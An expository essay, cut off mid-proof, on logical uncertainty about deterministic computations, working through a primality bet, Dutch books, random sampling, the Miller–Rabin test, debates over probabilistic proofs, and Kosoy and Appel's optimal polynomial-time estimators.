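# Logical Uncertainty About Deterministic Computations and the Use of Randomised Algorithms to Estimate It

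## Being unsure of an answer that is already fixed

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, when working it out would take too much time or computing power. A deterministic program with a known input has one output, and a given whole number either is prime or is not. Someone who cannot run the program or test the number can still hold a more or less reasonable opinion about the answer, and can express it as a credence, a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have worked since the middle of the twentieth century on how to assign credences and how to tell good ones from bad. Many of the algorithms they have proposed make random choices, even though nothing about the question is random.

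*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) introduces the problem with a bet. Two friends see a car with the number plate 7614829. One claims the number is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller whole numbers, and offers the other odds of 10 to 1. The other stakes one coin and wins ten if the number is prime. If the second friend has credence p that it is prime, the expected gain is 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 coins, so the bet is worth taking when p exceeds 1/11, about 9%.

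Factorising a seven-digit number in your head is impractical, but you can make a rough estimate of the probability that it is prime. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln n whole numbers near a large number n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For the number on the plate, 7614829, that gives 1/15.85, or 0.063. The number is also odd. Half of all whole numbers are even and practically none of those are prime, so primes are twice as dense among the odd numbers. A third of the odd numbers are multiples of 3, and excluding them multiplies the density by 3/2. A fifth of the remaining numbers are multiples of 5, and excluding those multiplies it by a further 5/4.

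| What the bettor has checked | Factor | Credence that 7614829 is prime |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | 1/ln n | 6.3% |
| Not divisible by 2 | × 2 | 12.6% |
| Not divisible by 3 | × 3/2 | 18.9% |
| Not divisible by 5 | × 5/4 | 23.7% |

Kosoy and Appel round the first figure to 0.06 and get 22%. With or without the rounding, the credence is more than twice the break-even point, so the bettor accepts.

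The bettor loses, because 7614829 = 271 × 28099, but that doesn't make the bet a bad one. Roughly 24% of numbers about this size with no factor of 2, 3 or 5 are prime, so a person who took the same bet on every such plate would gain about 1.6 coins per coin staked.

Checking 7, 11 and 13 as well would have raised the credence to about 33% by the same rule, since none of them divides the number on the plate. A bettor who continued through the primes in order would be a little over 60% confident after trying 269. The next prime, 271, divides the number, so the credence drops to 0. Each of the 54 divisions from 7 to 269 had moved the bettor further from the truth, even though the reasoning was faultless. A credence of this kind depends on how much work its holder has done as well as on the facts, and comparing it with one fixed answer is a poor test of whether it was reasonable.

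### Why the usual theories allow only 0 or 1

Under both standard interpretations of probability, the answer here is 0 or 1, not 24%. On the frequentist interpretation, a probability is the rate at which something happens over repeated trials, and testing 7614829 gives the same result every time. On the Bayesian interpretation, a probability is a degree of confidence, but the classical form of the theory treats lack of information as the only source of uncertainty. The bettor already has all the information, because the seven digits determine the answer. The bettor lacks computational resources, as Kosoy and Appel put it.

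*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, separates the two kinds of ignorance using the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. An observer who knows which algorithm the computer runs may still be unsure of the output because the input came from a coin toss that the observer did not see. Thinking cannot reveal how the coin fell, so somebody has to look. If the computer is instead working out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, there is no unseen input to look at, and the observer can reduce the uncertainty by thinking.

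In practice people treat the two cases much alike. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) considers the 10^100th digit of π, which as far as he knows nobody can compute in a reasonable time. He observes that most of us would give each of the ten possible values a credence of about one tenth. This guess has less support than the one about the number plate, which rests on the prime number theorem. When Yuan wrote, no one had proved that the digits of π occur equally often in the long run, so the one tenth rests on the digits computed so far and on there being no known reason to favour one value.

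Being unsure of an answer that is already fixed conflicts with a basic rule of probability theory, which is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7. Then that claim is a consequence of arithmetic, so any statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the rule, a reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same argument works for every provable statement, so a reasoner who obeys the rule gives all of them probability 1 and their negations probability 0. In the number plate example, the only credence the rule permits is 0. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, because the theory describes an agent who already knows every consequence of what it believes.

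A well-known argument supports the rule. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the person who takes it, that together guarantee a loss. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that only someone whose credences obey the laws of probability is safe from one. For logical questions the argument proves too much because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book just by knowing one logical fact that the customer does not. If the friend on the pavement had factorised the plate beforehand, offering 10 to 1 would have been a riskless way to collect a coin from anybody with a credence above 1/11. Kosoy and Appel stipulate that the friend is not exceptionally good at mental arithmetic and has very probably never seen the car before. The bettor can reasonably use a credence of 24% against a friend who is also guessing.

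### Early attempts at a repair

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (Good, 1950) has a short section headed "Degrees of belief concerning mathematical theorems", and his theory leaves some room for a limited reasoner. He treats a belief as depending on the proposition believed, the proposition assumed and the believer's state of mind, which varies with the person and the moment. He also presumes that a body of beliefs is reasonable until reasoning turns up a contradiction in it. By that standard, I think we can say only that the bettor has done nothing wrong *yet*, since 55 divisions would reveal the contradiction.

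In 1967 the discussion turned to the cost of finding the answer. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 1967) starts from a difficulty that the statistician Leonard Savage raised that year. A person who must risk money on a remote digit of π can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wanted an extension of probability theory that would account for this cost. Hacking proposed loosening the rule about implication so that it binds a person only once they have established that A implies B. The bettor may then keep a credence of 24% until they find the factor 271.

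Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) belongs to the same line of work and cites the randomised primality tests that computer scientists published in the 1970s.

Some philosophers, rather than loosen the theory, keep logical omniscience as a requirement on an ideally rational agent and regard the rest of us as falling short of it. That position is consistent, but it doesn't help a person decide whether to take the bet, since it implies only that they should believe the correct answer. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that Hacking's approach leaves open which probability to assign before the implication is proved. The loosened rule allows a bettor to assign 24% without being irrational, but it equally allows 2% or 90%.

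The reason to choose 24% over other figures is a record of similar cases. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, state that a person who has to answer quickly should give a probability close to 0.25 if the question belongs to a class whose members have been true 25% of the time. The difficulty is then in choosing the class. The number on the plate has seven digits, is odd and has no factor below 7, and each description gives a different figure. The narrower class is better because it uses more of what the bettor has time to find out. The narrowest class, which contains only 7614829, gives the right answer but requires the full computation.

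### Questions that a known computation settles

Kosoy and Appel list the claim about the number plate alongside two others. One is that there are no odd perfect numbers, where a perfect number is one that equals the sum of its smaller divisors (6 = 1 + 2 + 3). The other is that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers.

A bet on the plate can be settled in a predictable time, because dividing the number by every whole number up to its square root, 2,759, is certain to give the answer. A bet on odd perfect numbers, which Kosoy and Appel treat as an open question, has no such time limit. If one exists, finding it may take any length of time, and if none exists, no search will ever confirm that. A proof might, but nobody knows in advance whether a proof exists or how long it would take to find, and accepting it as final means being certain that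 the axioms behind it are consistent. A bet on the statement about infinite sets is even harder to settle, because mathematicians have shown that the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, neither prove nor refute it, and there is no way to check it directly.

The first kind of question is easier for a theory to address because its estimates can be scored. Once the computation finishes, anyone can compare the estimate with the result, and many such comparisons can show that one method of estimating beats another. Estimates about an open conjecture may never be scored, and it is unclear what would count as a score for an undecidable sentence. The distinction depends on what is settled in principle, so the 10^100th digit of π belongs with the number plate, even though a bet on that digit is unlikely to be resolved in anybody's lifetime.

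Kosoy and Appel allow any mathematical question that can be written as a finite string of bits. An estimator is an algorithm that takes a question and returns a number as its guess within a time limit. They judge an estimator by its average performance over questions drawn from a specified source.

### Error, time, coins and advice

Squared error measures performance. It is the square of the difference between the estimate and the true answer. For a yes-or-no question, the true answer is 1 or 0, and the squared error is also called the Brier score. A credence of 0.24 that the number on the plate is prime has an error of 0.24², about 0.06, because the number is not prime. If it were prime, the error would be 0.76², about 0.58.

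This measure rewards honesty. Suppose a fraction p of the questions in some class have the answer yes, and an estimator that cannot tell them apart returns the same number q for all of them. Its average squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is smallest when q = p. For numbers like the plate, where p is about 0.237, the best constant answer has an average error of 0.181. Answering 0 every time, which is right on three plates out of four, scores 0.237, and a noncommittal 0.5 scores 0.25. The remaining 0.181 is the price of not being able to tell the primes from the composites, and an estimator can reduce it only by doing more work on each question. Other scoring rules reward honest probabilities too. Kosoy and Appel prefer this one because, by their account, no other rule still does so when the unknown quantity can be any number rather than just 0 or 1.

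By the usual convention, an algorithm is feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. The length of a number is its count of digits. Trial division does not run in polynomial time, because every two extra digits multiply the work by ten, and a hundred-digit number may need around 10^50 divisions. The convention is crude, since an algorithm whose running time grows as the hundredth power of the length counts as feasible but is useless in practice. However, it does not depend on the details of the machine.

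Kosoy and Appel track three resources, including time and randomness. A deterministic algorithm follows the same steps and returns the same output whenever it receives the same input. A randomised algorithm may also use coin flips, called random bits, to decide what to do next, so two runs on the same input can return different outputs.

The third resource, advice, is a string given to the algorithm that may depend on the size of the problem but not on the particular question. For seven-digit plates, the advice might be a list of all the primes up to 3,162, the square root of ten million rounded down. The list shortens the work on every plate but doesn't depend on which plate has just driven past. The effort of compiling the advice is not counted, however large it is, so advice can help more than it seems to.

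### The credence and the chance of error

Randomised algorithms introduce a second probability that is easy to mistake for the first. For example, a very poor randomised primality test might draw a whole number at random from 2 to 2,759, divide the plate number by it, and output "composite" if there is no remainder and "prime" otherwise. The only number in that range that divides 7614829 is 271, so the test gives the wrong answer on this plate with probability 2757/2758, or 99.96%. The test is never wrong on a plate of similar size whose number is prime.

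The 99.96% is a frequency over coin flips with the question held fixed, and anybody can check it by running the test many times on the same plate. The bettor's 24% is not a frequency of this kind, because a deterministic rule produces the same figure on every run. If anything varies, it is the plate. Repeating the test with new coin flips makes it less likely to miss the factor, but repeating the bettor's calculation changes nothing.

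The chance of error also doesn't determine the credence by itself, because the credence depends on where the number came from. Suppose a much better test always passes a prime and wrongly passes any given composite with probability one in a million. If only one candidate in a million was prime to begin with, wrongly passed composites are about as common as primes among the numbers that pass. The credence that a passing number is prime should then be close to one half, rather than 999,999 in a million.

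## Random sampling and random tests

Random sampling helps most when the fixed answer is an average. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits and one output bit outputs 1 on some fraction of its possible inputs. This fraction is a definite number, but finding it exactly means running the circuit on all 2^100 inputs, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion runs a second.

Monte Carlo sampling estimates the fraction of inputs on which the circuit outputs 1 by testing a small number of random inputs. Each run sets the circuit's 100 input bits by coin flips and records the output. After N runs, the estimate is the number of 1s divided by N. If the true fraction is p, every run has probability p of producing a 1, whatever happened on the other runs, so the estimate tends to settle near p as N grows.

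An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 shows how quickly. The probability that the estimate misses p by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). If δ is the chance of a miss that one is willing to tolerate, setting the bound equal to δ and solving for N gives

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, so N = 3.689/0.0002, or about 18,400 runs. The number of input bits doesn't appear in the formula, so a circuit with a million input bits needs the same 18,400 runs, although each run takes more coin flips and probably more time. Reducing the chance of a larger error from one in twenty to one in a million takes about four times as many runs, or 72,500. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 at the original 95% confidence takes a hundred times as many.

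The guarantee depends on choosing the inputs at random. The first 18,400 inputs in numerical order all begin with 85 zeros. If the circuit copies its first input bit to the output, testing only those inputs would give an estimate of 0, though the true fraction is one half. Hoeffding's bound holds for every circuit because the coin flips that choose the inputs don't depend on how the circuit works.

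The 95% is a frequency over coin flips, meaning that at least nineteen in twenty batches of 18,400 runs give an estimate within 0.01 of p. If somebody draws an input at random and asks for the output before running the circuit, a sensible credence that it is 1 is close to the estimate. The bettor with the number plate could have found the 24% this way without the prime number theorem, by drawing random numbers of about the same size with no factor of 2, 3 or 5, testing each by trial division and counting the primes.

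### Rare events and single answers

Suppose the circuit outputs 1 on one input in a billion. There are about 10^21 such inputs, but 18,400 random runs will miss all of them with probability 99.998%, and the estimate will be 0. This is consistent with Hoeffding's bound, because 0 is well within 0.01 of the truth. But 0 is a bad answer if an output of 1 means the failure of a device that people use a billion times a year. If one run happened to output 1, the estimate would be 1/18,400, about 54,000 times too high.

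After 18,400 zeros, one can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3/18,400, or 0.016%. If p is 10^−9, a 95% chance of seeing at least one 1 takes three billion runs, and measuring p to within a tenth of its value takes nearly 400 billion. Squared error barely reflects this difficulty, since an estimate of 0 has a squared error of only 10^−18. Anyone who cares about rare failures has to judge an estimate by its ratio to the true value, and probably needs a method that uses the circuit's structure instead of random sampling.

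Sampling helps even less when the answer is not an average. A program that computes the 10^100th digit of π has no input to vary. Sampling digits at positions we can compute would only support the usual guess that each value has probability one tenth, and more samples would not make it safer to apply that guess to the distant digit.

Some yes-or-no questions can be turned into averages, though. For primality, the average is the fraction of trial divisors that leave no remainder, which is 0 for a prime and 1/2758 for the number on the plate. Telling those two fractions apart by random sampling is the rare-event problem again. A 95% chance of hitting the divisor 271 requires about 8,300 random divisions, while 2,758 divisions in order would settle the question for certain. A useful random test needs a fraction that is 0 for every prime and large for every composite.

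### The Miller–Rabin test

Rabin (1980) gives a randomised primality test in *Probabilistic Algorithm for Testing Primality*. The test uses a condition that Gary Miller published in 1976. *Four Primality Testing Algorithms* credits M. Artjuhov with first proposing the algorithm in the 1960s.

The test relies on two facts about a prime number n. If you raise any whole number b from 1 to n − 1 to the power n − 1 and divide by n, the remainder is 1. Also, only two numbers below n have a square that leaves remainder 1, namely 1 and n − 1. A composite number can break either rule. One round goes as follows:

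1. Write n − 1 as 2^s × m, where m is odd.
2. Choose a number b, called the base, at random from 1 to n − 1.
3. Find the remainder when you divide b^m by n. Square it and take the remainder again, s times in all. The last remainder on the list belongs to b^(n−1).
4. If the last remainder is not 1, n is composite. If the list starts with 1, n passes. Otherwise look at the remainder just before the first 1: n passes if this is n − 1, and is composite if it is anything else.

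Rabin originally used greatest common divisors in the last step, and in a note added in 1978 he credited Donald Knuth and others with simplifying it.

The number 91, which is 7 × 13, shows why the second rule matters. Here n − 1 is 2 × 45. With base 3, the remainder of 3^45 is 27, and 27² = 729 = 8 × 91 + 1, so the list is 27, 1. The last remainder is 1, as it would be for a prime, but 27 is neither 1 nor 90, so 91 is composite. Rabin calls a base that exposes a composite number a witness. Of the 90 bases for 91, 18 are not witnesses. For example, the list starts with 1 for base 9 and with 90 for base 10, so 91 passes both times.

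A prime passes every round of the test. Rabin proved that for every composite number above 4, at least three quarters of the bases are witnesses. Such a number therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/4, and passes k rounds with probability at most 1/4^k if the bases are chosen independently.

Some numbers come very close to this limit. One of Rabin's examples is 652969351 = 271 × 811 × 2971, which 24.87% of bases fail to expose. For this number, m is half of n − 1. If the base b shares no factor with n, dividing b^m by any of the three primes leaves a remainder of 1 or of one less than the prime, which counts as −1. Each sign occurs for half of these bases, independently for the three primes. The number passes only if all three signs agree, which happens in two cases out of eight. A base that shares a factor with n always exposes it, so the figure is slightly below 25%.

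The number on the plate is also divisible by 271, but it is much easier to identify as composite. Only 162 of its 7,614,828 bases, or about one in 47,000, fail to show that it is composite, and base 2 succeeds. Rabin reports that whenever he tested a composite number, the first or second base was a witness.

The test is also fast. For a hundred-digit number, one round takes roughly a thousand multiplications and divisions, compared with around 10^50 for trial division. Rabin and V. Pratt used it on a medium-sized 1970s computer to identify 2^400 − 593 as the largest prime below 2^400. Such searches took them minutes at most for each number they found.

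### From an error rate to a credence

A person who starts with credence p that a number is prime, and then sees it pass k rounds, can update by Bayes' rule. A prime passes with probability 1 and a composite with probability at most 1/4^k, so

new credence ≥ p / (p + (1 − p)/4^k).

For the plate, p is 24%. If a number with that starting credence passes one round, the credence rises to at least 0.24/(0.24 + 0.19), or 56%. The table compares this with a random number of about a hundred digits, for which the prime number theorem gives a starting credence of 1 in 230.

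| Rounds passed | Chance that a composite passes, at most | Credence from 24%, at least | Credence from 0.43%, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 24% | 0.43% |
| 1 | 25% | 56% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 83% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 95% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 82% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 99.9997% | 99.98% |

If the number fails any round, the credence drops to 0 and stays there.

Each passed round multiplies the odds in favour of "prime" by at least four. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran, 2009) points out that the number of rounds needed to reach a given level of confidence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the initial odds against. Six passed rounds are enough to raise a credence of 24% to 99.9%, and fifteen are enough if the starting credence is one in a million. People who disagree about the starting credence will soon agree for practical purposes.

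The factor of four applies to every round because Rabin's bound holds for each composite number separately. An average error rate over many numbers could not be multiplied across rounds like this. The composites that pass one round include a disproportionate share of numbers like 652969351, which pass unusually often, so a second pass would be weaker evidence than the first.

The test also reduces the average squared error. For numbers like the plate, the best constant answer has an error of 0.181. If an estimator runs one round, answering 0 when the number fails and giving the credence in the table when it passes, its error is at most 0.106. With five rounds, the error is below 0.001.

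More rounds of the test can raise confidence only so far. Rabin notes that with 30 rounds the chance of error is below 10^−18, which seems small compared with the frequency of machine errors. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a machine or programming error has made a composite number pass should not be much more than 99.9999% sure that the number is prime, however many rounds it passes.

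### What a passed test justifies

Rabin would not accept the last two columns of the table as probabilities that a number is prime. With 50 rounds the chance of error is at most 1/2^100, but he warns that concluding that a number which passes is prime with probability 1 − 1/2^100 is "nonsensical since n is either prime or not". He takes the bound to mean that 2^100 runs of the test should produce at most about one wrong answer, even if every run tests the same number. He writes that a number which passes is "asserted to be prime" and avoids the common term "probable prime".

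He is right that the error bound is not a credence, but his reason would rule out the bettor's 24% as well. His reading also leaves out that the share of composites among the numbers that pass can be much higher than the error bound. Suppose somebody runs five rounds of the test on each of a million random hundred-digit numbers. About 4,300 are prime and all of these pass, along with up to 970 composites. Rabin's bound allows that many mistakes, yet as many as 18% of the numbers declared prime are composite. His main use for the test was a search of this kind, through candidates that are mostly composite. With the 30 rounds of Rabin's worked example, the difference stops mattering, because even a million composites would be very unlikely to produce one false pass.

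Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, agree that the test does not produce a probability by itself, and treat its answer as evidence. They define the weight of evidence that a result gives a hypothesis as the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by the sum of its probabilities under all the competing hypotheses. For one passed round, the weight in favour of "prime" is at least 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.8. (Halpern and Pucella use a weaker bound of one half and get 2/3.) A weight α turns a starting credence β into a new credence of

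αβ / (αβ + (1 − α)(1 − β)).

With α at 0.8 and β at 0.24, this gives 56%, as Bayes' rule did. With β at 0.0043, it gives 1.7%. The weight is the same in both cases, so two people can agree on what the test showed and still disagree about whether the number is prime.

Halpern and Pucella suggest that a person with no starting credence can ask what credence they would have to assume in order to act. The bet on the plate was one coin to win ten. After one passed round, it is worth taking for anyone whose prior credence was above 1/41, or 2.4%. A bettor with a prior credence of 6.3%, based only on the number's size, should refuse the bet before the test but accept it after a pass. I think this is the most useful account for making a decision, because it separates the test's evidence from the person's prior credence.

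Applying it to a particular number raises the problem of logical omniscience again. Halpern and Pucella imagine an agent, Alice, who is given a number n. In the usual model of knowledge, n is the same in every situation she considers possible, so it is prime in all of them or in none, and the model implies that she knows the answer before she runs the test. They avoid this by letting her consider impossible situations, in which n is prime, or is composite with one or another number of witnesses, even though arithmetic allows only one of these. Easwaran faces the same difficulty, because the standard theory does not define the chance that n would pass "if it were composite" when n is prime. He notes that Gaifman's theory, which assigns probabilities only to a limited set of sentences, such as those short enough for the reasoner to grasp, can handle this test. A bettor can also avoid the problem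 by reading the figures in the table as frequencies among plates of the same kind.

### Can a passed test replace a proof?

Mathematicians do not accept a passed random test as a proof, and philosophers disagree about whether they have a good reason. In *more on probabilistic proofs*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Fallis describes the position he took in a 1997 article. He asked what essential role conventional proofs have in establishing a truth that probabilistic proofs cannot fill. He was inclined to think that there is none, and that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, ought to publish results confirmed by probabilistic proofs.

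He argues from what mathematicians already accept. The classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of algebra, has a proof of around 10,000 pages by dozens of people. According to Easwaran, no single person has been able to follow all of it, and it almost certainly contains some invalid steps, though experts could probably repair them. Fifteen passed rounds of the test have an error rate below one in a billion. If the standard is confidence in the conclusion, it is hard to see why mathematicians should accept the long proof but reject the test.

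The philosopher Neil Tennant replied that evidence of this kind is inferior to deductive proof, which Fallis (1998), in *More on probabilistic proof*, said was not a foregone conclusion. In a message quoted by Goodman (2003) in *Epistemology and the Philosophy of Mathematics*, Fallis argues that evidence for a finite claim is also evidence that a proof of it exists. This responds to a possible defence of Tennant's view, that the purpose of a proof is to show that the claim follows from the axioms. For example, trial division always proves a number prime or composite, so a person who is 99.7% sure that a number is prime should be 99.7% sure that a proof of its primality exists.

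*Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* gives a different reason for denying that a passed test is enough for knowledge. Most philosophers who study knowledge deny that someone holding a lottery ticket can know from the odds alone that it will lose. The paper argues that if a passed test is enough for knowledge, then the odds are enough too. The chances of error are comparable. Ten passed rounds from a starting credence of 24% leave about three chances in a million of being wrong, and a ticket in a million-ticket lottery has one chance in a million of winning.

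Easwaran had already pointed out that the ticket holder's odds would look the same whether the ticket was a winner or a loser, whereas the outcome of the test depends on the number. A prime always passes ten rounds, while a composite passes them less than once in a million times. This is a reason to rate the test above the lottery odds as a source of knowledge, but it doesn't affect how much anyone should bet, because at equal credences the two bets are worth the same.

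Easwaran also accepts Fallis's comparisons for the sake of argument, but he thinks that mathematicians want something else, which he calls transferability. A proof is transferable if an expert can become convinced by considering its steps, without trusting the author. Readers of a probabilistic proof can check every published base and calculation, but they have to take the author's word that the bases were chosen at random. The composite number on the plate, 7614829, passes the test for 162 bases, so a dishonest author could publish a hundred of them, and every calculation would be correct. A reader who believed that those bases were random would be practically certain that the number was prime.

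Agreeing on a fixed list of bases doesn't solve the problem, because someone who knows the list may be able to choose a composite number that passes the test for every base on it. Davenport's *Primality Testing Revisited* discusses a 29-digit product of two primes that Rabin's algorithm reports as "probably prime" for every base in a fixed set. A base chosen at random would show that this number is composite seven times out of eight.

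Easwaran treats computer proofs as a borderline case, though he believes that they are transferable in principle. DonanımHaber's *Türk matematikçi Riemann hipotezini yapay zeka ile çözdü* reports that Levent Alpöge produced a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 with the AI model Claude, and that the proof has about 17 million lines. Few people will read much of it, but anybody can run the checker on the same lines. A reader who repeats a Miller–Rabin test with new coin flips instead gets new evidence of the same quality, as a scientist does by repeating an experiment. On Easwaran's view, this evidence is reproducible but isn't the author's argument, and he leaves open whether mathematicians should settle for reproducibility.

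Transferability concerns what a community can check, and Easwaran says that it is irrelevant to what an individual mathematician should believe. The bettor who runs the test on the pavement knows where the bases came from. The bases don't have to come from a physically random source. Easwaran argues that the last digits of a computer's clock will do, even if the moment when a person presses the key was determined in advance. The person only needs to have no reason to expect some bases more than others. Their credence that the next base will fail to expose the number, conditional on its being composite, is then at most one quarter, and they can use Bayes' rule as before.

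## The best estimate a time limit allows

The bettor's 24% came from a class of similar numbers and from how much arithmetic a person can do on the pavement. Kosoy and Appel formalise both. They place a question in a class, put a probability distribution on the class, and look for the algorithm with the least average squared error among those that run within a time limit. The number this algorithm returns for a question is their version of a probability or, when the answer can be any number, of an expected value.

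### A model with one permitted observation

Kosoy and Appel start with a finite model without computers. It has a finite set of questions, a distribution D over them, a true answer f(x) for each question x, and a function m that gives each question a label m(x). Somebody draws a question from D and tells you only its label. An estimator counts as efficient in this model if it returns the same number for all questions with the same label.

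The best efficient estimator P returns the average answer among the questions that share the label, weighted by D. Probability theory calls this the conditional expectation of f(x) given m(x). It is the best because, within any group of questions, returning q instead of the group's average a adds exactly (q − a)² to the average error. For any other efficient estimator Q, therefore,

average error of Q = average error of P + average of (Q − P)².

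Suppose all whole numbers near 7.6 million are equally likely, and let f be 1 for primes and 0 for composites. The label records which of 2, 3 and 5 divide the number, so there are eight labels. For seven of them, f is always 0. The eighth covers the 4/15 of numbers not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and 23.7% of those are prime. The best efficient estimator returns 0.237 for these numbers and 0 for the rest, with an average error of 4/15 × 0.237 × 0.763, or 0.048. Without any information about the number, the best estimate is always 0.063, with an average error of 0.059.

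| Primes tried | Numbers with no factor found | Credence that such a number is prime | Average squared error over all numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.3% | 0.059 |
| 2 | 50% | 12.6% | 0.055 |
| 2, 3 | 33% | 18.9% | 0.051 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 27% | 23.7% | 0.048 |
| All up to 13 | 19% | 33% | 0.042 |
| All up to 269 | 10% | 64% | 0.023 |
| All up to 2,759 | 6.3% | 100% | 0 |

Every division from 7 to 269 moved the credence for the plate 7614829 further from the truth. Over the whole class, however, the same divisions cut the average error from 0.048 to 0.023. A bettor who keeps dividing is therefore following the better rule, even though it does worse on this number.

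### From labels to running time

The bettor had enough information but too little time, so Kosoy and Appel replace the requirement "depends only on the label" with "runs in polynomial time". They also replace the single distribution with a sequence of distributions, because a program can store the correct answers to any finite list of questions. A distributional estimation problem is a bounded function f together with a distribution D^k for each size k. For example, D^k might make all k-digit numbers equally likely.

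An algorithm P with bounded outputs is an optimal polynomial-time estimator for the problem if, for every polynomial-time algorithm Q,

E[(P(k, x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, x) − f(x))²] + ε(k).

E is the average over questions x drawn from D^k and over any coin flips the algorithm makes. The margin ε may depend on Q. In the basic version, ε must be negligible, meaning that for every fixed d it eventually falls below 1/k^d. Kosoy and Appel also let ε shrink more slowly and allow different limits on random bits and advice, provided that P and its rivals have the same limits. The definition doesn't guarantee that such a P exists, and whether one does often depends on advice.

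Under this definition, 24% is not the right answer for large numbers of the same kind as the plate. The Miller–Rabin test with k rounds runs in polynomial time on k-digit numbers and is wrong with probability at most 1/4^k, so an optimal estimator of primality must also be almost perfect, and one that stopped after dividing by 5 would not be optimal. The number plate is a better example of the finite model, in which the limit is three divisions, than of the definition that follows from it. The full definition gives a probability well away from 0 and 1 only for questions that no polynomial-time algorithm can answer reliably.

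The definition also does not constrain P at any particular size. P would still be optimal if we changed it on every number of up to seven thousand digits. The theorems below share this limitation, though most of their proofs use an inequality that holds at each size separately.

### An opponent with the same time limit

Garrabrant and colleagues objected to Dutch books for logical questions because a bookmaker can win just by knowing one more fact than the customer. Kosoy and Appel's second definition avoids this problem by holding the bookmaker to the same time limit as the customer.

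Suppose that a contract pays f(x) coins, so that for a yes-or-no question it pays one coin if the answer is yes. The estimator offers to buy or sell contracts at the price P(x). An opponent looks at the question and the price, and decides to buy some number S of contracts, or to sell if S is negative, up to a fixed maximum. The opponent's average profit is

E[(f(x) − P(x)) × S(x, P(x))].

P meets the second definition if this profit is within a negligible amount of 0 for every polynomial-time opponent. Losses count as well as profits, because an opponent who reliably loses could win by reversing every trade. Kosoy and Appel call such an estimator inexploitable.

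An estimator that quotes 0.063 on every plate loses coins to an opponent who can divide by 2, 3 and 5. The opponent buys one contract when none of the three divides the number, sells one otherwise, and averages a profit of 0.093 coins a plate. If the estimator instead quotes 0.237 when none of the three divides the number and 0 otherwise, as in the finite model, the price is right on average under every label, and an opponent who sees only the label makes nothing on average.

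The idea comes from geometry. If we treat functions as vectors, the efficient algorithms behave roughly like a flat plane, and the true answer f is a point off it. The nearest point on the plane is the estimate with the least squared error, and the line from that point to f is perpendicular to the plane, which is why Kosoy and Appel call their results linking the two definitions orthogonality theorems.

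To get from least error to inexploitability, suppose an opponent who trades at most one contract at a time makes an average profit of g. Then P + tS, for a small number t, is a rival estimator. It moves the price up where the opponent buys and down where the opponent sells. Its average error is

E[(P − f)²] − 2tg + t²E[S²],

and since S² is at most 1, choosing t = g lowers the error by at least g². If no efficient rival can beat P by more than ε, then g is at most √ε. On the plates, a profit of 0.093 implies a possible improvement of at least 0.0086, and the real one is 0.011.

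The square root weakens the result most. An estimator whose error is within a millionth of the least possible may still lose a thousandth of a coin per question to a clever opponent. The rival also needs a little extra advice, because the best t can change with the size k. Kosoy and Appel need t only to the nearest power of two, so a string of logarithmic length is always enough.

The reverse direction loses nothing and needs no advice. For any rival Q,

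E[(P − f)²] + E[(Q − P)²] = E[(Q − f)²] + 2E[(Q − P)(f − P)].

The last term is twice the profit of an opponent who trusts Q over P and buys Q − P contracts at price P. If P is inexploitable, that profit is nearly 0, so Q's error cannot be noticeably smaller than P's.

Kosoy and Appel note that letting the opponent see the price matters only when P flips coins. An opponent with the same resources can run a deterministic P to find the price, but running a randomised P would produce different flips, so the opponent would not know which price P had quoted.

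### A question that is a coin flip in practice

The clearest case of a probability strictly between 0 and 1 comes from cryptography. An efficient algorithm can compute a one-way function h, but given h(x) for a random x, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Much of cryptography depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

A hard-core predicate of h is a single bit B(x) that anyone who has x can compute, but that nobody who has only h(x) can efficiently guess with a success rate noticeably above one half. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin showed how to make one from any one-way function. Their method draws a second random string y, as long as x, and makes y public along with h(x). The bit is 1 if the number of positions where x and y both have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. If x is 10110 and y is 01100, the only such position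 is the third, so the bit is 1.

If h never sends two inputs to the same output, the published strings determine the answer completely, just as the seven digits determine whether the plate is prime. Kosoy and Appel prove that always answering 1/2 is nevertheless an optimal polynomial-time estimator. Its squared error is exactly 1/4 on every question. Suppose that some efficient Q did better, with an average error of 1/4 − δ, where δ is not negligible. The proof turns Q into a guesser:

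1. Limit Q's output to the range from 0 to 1, which can only reduce its error.
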